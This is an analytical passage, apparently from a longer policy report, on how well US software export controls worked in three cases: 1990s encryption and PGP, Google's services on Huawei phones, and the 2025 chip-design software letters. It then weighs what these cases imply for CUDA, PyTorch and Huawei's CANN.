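China's draft list is too new to show results, but the United States has tried several times to keep software from foreign users. Three of those attempts had very different outcomes.

| | Encryption, until 2000 | Google's services on Huawei phones, since 2019 | Chip-design software, May to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Washington control? | Strong encryption, including source code | Google's closed apps and services | Software and know-how for designing chips |
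| Who held it? | Many companies, universities and hobbyists | Google | Mainly three companies |
| Were there substitutes? | Free public programs and, later, more foreign products | Many in China, few abroad | Weaker Chinese tools |
| What did the target do? | Foreign users downloaded public code or wrote their own | Huawei built its own services and operating system | Chinese designers had little time to respond |
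| How long did the effect last? | About forty years | Years abroad, hardly at all in China | Less than six weeks |
| Why did the control end or stay? | It hurt American business, and public code got around it | It stays, and costs Google little | Washington lifted it, apparently in a trade deal |

### Encryption and the publication of PGP

For decades after the Second World War, almost all encryption was military, and the State Department treated it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how an exporter needed an individual licence and had to name the final customer, which a company that sold through resellers often couldn't do. Approval took weeks or months. The rules applied even when buyers could get the same product elsewhere.

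The controls also kept strong encryption out of products sold inside the United States, where it was legal. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, attribute this to foreign sales, which made up more than half of a typical American computer company's total. The company couldn't easily add strong encryption later for American customers, because engineers have to build it into a product from the start. Making two versions was expensive, and selling a stronger one at home would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse.

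In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own standard for unclassified data.

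Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had by then written a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the case was dropped. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Exporting the code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting it in print did not, and the government never challenged the book.

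### What the Bernstein and Junger rulings decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the course of the case:

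- In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel accepted that source code was speech for the purposes of the First Amendment.
- In August 1997, she found the Commerce Department's encryption rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, which means a requirement to get permission before speaking. Two weeks later she put her order on hold while the government appealed.
- On 6 May 1999, a panel of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her decision by two votes to one.
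- On 30 September 1999, the same court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case again.
- In April 2000, after the government had loosened its rules, the court sent the case back without a new hearing.
- In July 2003, Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules, meaning that he didn't have enough of a personal stake in them to sue.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) is not a binding precedent, and Bernstein lost in the end, though people often cite his case as the one that freed encryption. The opinion's reasoning is still useful. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, that there was no deadline once an application reached the President, and that no court could review the result. They expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

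Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter that contained such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and the ruling is still precedent in the four states the court covers. The court didn't strike down the controls, however. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules, and said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech.

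A rule against publishing kernels for Ascend would face both arguments. Under the standard in Junger's case, the government would have to show that the rule reduces a real harm "in a direct and material way", which would be difficult because the public code is already in China. The government could more easily answer the procedural complaints in Bernstein's case by setting short deadlines and providing a right of appeal to a court. Neither case settles whether the Constitution protects compiled software such as most of Nvidia's libraries.

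### Why Washington gave up on encryption

The government announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post open-source encryption code without a review if they emailed the Bureau its web address. Americans could also help foreigners who were working with that code, the kind of help that a ban on contributions to vLLM-Ascend would forbid.

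Diffie and Landau's explanation is mostly economic. Online commerce needed encryption, American companies were losing their dominance, and Congress was close to changing the law itself. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the controls had kept its security weak. Open source made the controls even harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an open operating system exported without it far more easily than to a closed one.

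The courts probably added to the pressure, but they didn't force the change, since no final judgment went against the government. Washington still required licences for many sales to foreign governments, whose communications were a main target of American intelligence. The remaining controls covered a small number of large customers whom officials could identify.

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy of controlling encryption succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That is a long time for a software control, and a reason to be cautious about saying that such controls never work. But for most of that period, encryption came in finished products from identifiable companies, and few people outside governments wanted it.

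### Google's services and Huawei's phones

After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its closed software for new Huawei phones. Google publishes the basic Android system as open source, so Huawei could keep using it. But a phone maker needs Google's permission to install the Play Store, Google Maps, Gmail and the background services that many other apps rely on.

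Huawei phones already on sale kept Google's services under a temporary US licence, but the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2019 that its smartphone sales abroad had fallen by 40% in a month. Customers seem to have been reluctant to buy a phone that might stop getting updates. Huawei's first flagship without Google's services, the Mate 30, did not come out until September.

Losing Google's services hardly mattered in China, because most of them were already unavailable there and people used Chinese app stores. Huawei sold about 240 million phones worldwide in 2019, up from 206 million the year before, as Chinese customers bought more. Its phone business shrank drastically after 2020, but that is poor evidence of the effect of losing Google, because by then the US government had also cut off its supply of advanced chips and Huawei had sold its budget brand, Honor. The early fall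 in sales abroad is better evidence because it came before the chip restrictions.

Huawei responded by building its own app store and an operating system, HarmonyOS. The versions it put on phones from 2021 still contained Android's open-source code. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports that the first version without that code, HarmonyOS 5, came out in October 2024, more than five years after the Entity listing. HarmonyOS 5 and its successors took about another 25 months to reach 100 million phones, tablets and computers.

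The count of 100 million comes from Huawei, but TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) reports that an outside tracker reached a similar number a week earlier. Other figures are less informative. Huawei reports 12 million registered developers and 460,000 apps and services, or about 26 developers for each, so most of those developers can't be very active. China's industry ministry ranks HarmonyOS third among the world's mobile systems, according to TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world’s third-largest mobile operating system, China’s MIIT says* (2026), but Android and Apple's iOS have nearly all the users, so the third-largest system can still have a very small share. Even in China, HarmonyOS's share may be only 7.8%, although Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) takes that number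 from an anonymous tipster on social media.

*Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article, quotes experts who see the system as proof that Chinese companies can become self-reliant under sanctions. That is a fair reading of what happened in China, but it doesn't show that Huawei has won back the foreign customers it lost.

The restriction has lasted partly because Google has little reason to fight it. A customer in Spain who gave up on Huawei probably bought a Samsung or Xiaomi phone, which comes with Google's services.

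### Chip-design software, May to July 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and check that the design will work. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to EDA companies, including Cadence and Synopsys, instead of issuing a public rule. Cadence's letter required a licence to supply EDA software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China. BIS said such deals posed an unacceptable risk of military use (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The companies cut off their Chinese customers' access, and Synopsys suspended its financial forecast while it worked out what the letter would cost (Wccftech, *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software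 Restrictions On China*).

BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. They had lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens, whose letters were dated 23 May, and 34 days for Synopsys, which says it received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had resumed sales and support in China by 3 July (Ma and Zhong, 2025, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*).

Little public evidence shows how much work Chinese designers lost. Designing an advanced chip usually takes a year or more, so even a complete stop of 40 days would have lengthened a one-year project by only about a tenth. Many engineers could probably keep using software they had already installed, at least until their licence keys expired. The delay may have been serious for a company that was about to send a design to the factory and needed technical support, even if the average delay was small.

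Huawei's case shows more about the effects of a long cut-off, because the company lost normal access to American design software when it was put on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei said in 2023 that it had developed design tools with Chinese partners for chips at 14 nanometres and above, an older generation of manufacturing. It has also kept releasing new Ascend chips, although BIS presumes that they were probably designed with American software. Losing the suppliers' support evidently didn't stop Huawei from designing AI chips, though it may well have made the work slower and the chips worse.

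Washington probably lifted the restrictions in return for something. Tom's Hardware describes the reversal as an exchange for rare earths, metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. TechNode (2025) says more cautiously that the reversal may have resulted from trade talks in June. The risk of military use can't have changed much in 40 days, so Washington seems to have valued the restrictions more as something to trade than as protection against that risk. If so, the dependence gave Washington leverage, but only for one deal.

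Chinese suppliers have since been trying to fill the gaps in the domestic tools. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that Empyrean, a Chinese EDA company, is buying firms that make software for checking designs, placing and connecting components, and simplifying circuits. China was already supporting such companies before 2025, so the letters can't be the only cause. American suppliers haven't given up on the Chinese market. In October 2026, IT之家, a Chinese technology site, relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Synopsys was exploring work with Chinese AI labs on design tools for China.

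Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule doesn't include a new restriction on design software.

### How well a simple pattern holds up

These cases suggest that software controls hurt their target when the software is closed, changes often and comes from a few companies, and fail when the source code is public. Huawei's phones are the best evidence, because the same legal restriction, on the same date, cut the company off from the closed part of Android but not from the open part.

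But by this pattern, losing Google's services should have hurt Huawei in China too, and it didn't, because closed software gives a government leverage only over people who need it. Encryption doesn't fit perfectly either. Many companies sold it, yet the controls worked for decades because the leading companies were American and wanted to sell the same product everywhere. One government's authority over the main suppliers may be enough, even if there are dozens of them.

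It also matters whether a copy keeps working without its supplier. A copy of PGP kept working without any further contact with Zimmermann. The Play Store does not work without Google's servers, and design software usually needs a valid licence key. Closed software that runs indefinitely on the customer's own machine falls between these cases.

How long a control lasts seems to depend on how much it harms the country that imposes it. The encryption rules cost American companies more and more foreign business. The EDA letters threatened three companies' sales while China was restricting rare earths. The Google restriction, which does Americans very little harm, is the only one of the three still in force.

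Three well-known cases can't prove any of this. The closed products in them also changed often and came from few suppliers, so the cases don't show which of these features matters most.

### CUDA, PyTorch and CANN compared with these cases

CUDA is most like chip-design software. It is mostly closed, Nvidia updates it constantly, and many Chinese companies rely on it. But unlike chip-design software, CUDA has no licence key that expires every year, so a cut-off would hurt only gradually. Some customers might react sooner, as phone buyers did in 2019. They might stop planning new projects on Nvidia chips.

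A CUDA cut-off might also last longer than the EDA letters did. Nvidia now expects no data-centre revenue from China, so it would have much less to lose than Synopsys had. But Beijing could still retaliate, and the events of 2025 suggest that Washington will trade away a software restriction when it badly needs minerals.

PyTorch is comparable to PGP and the open part of Android because its source code is public. PGP is the weaker comparison, because a user could encrypt email with the same version for years, whereas an AI lab wants a framework that keeps up with new models and chips. The 1990s rules also used key length as a simple measure of encryption strength, but officials have no similar measure for deciding which parts of PyTorch are dangerous.

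Android's open code is a closer match. It let Huawei keep selling phones for years while the company wrote a replacement. PyTorch is doing much the same for Ascend while Huawei improves the layers underneath. Huawei eventually dropped Android's code, but it has less reason to drop PyTorch, because its customers already know it.

CANN resembles HarmonyOS in that Huawei owns both and built up both under American pressure, so Washington can't withdraw either. HarmonyOS was harder to make useful in one respect, because a phone needs thousands of apps from different companies before most people will buy it, while CANN becomes useful to a large lab once it runs that lab's few main models well. This is a reason to expect CANN to mature faster for leading labs than HarmonyOS did for the public, though ordinary companies with unusual code may have to wait as long as phone users did.

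Speed and supply are bigger obstacles for CANN than they were for HarmonyOS. A phone owner may not notice that an app runs 20% slower, but an AI company has to buy more chips to make up for it. HarmonyOS 5 and its successors spread to an average of 4 million devices a month, while Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's Ascend output this year averages 125,000 chips a month.
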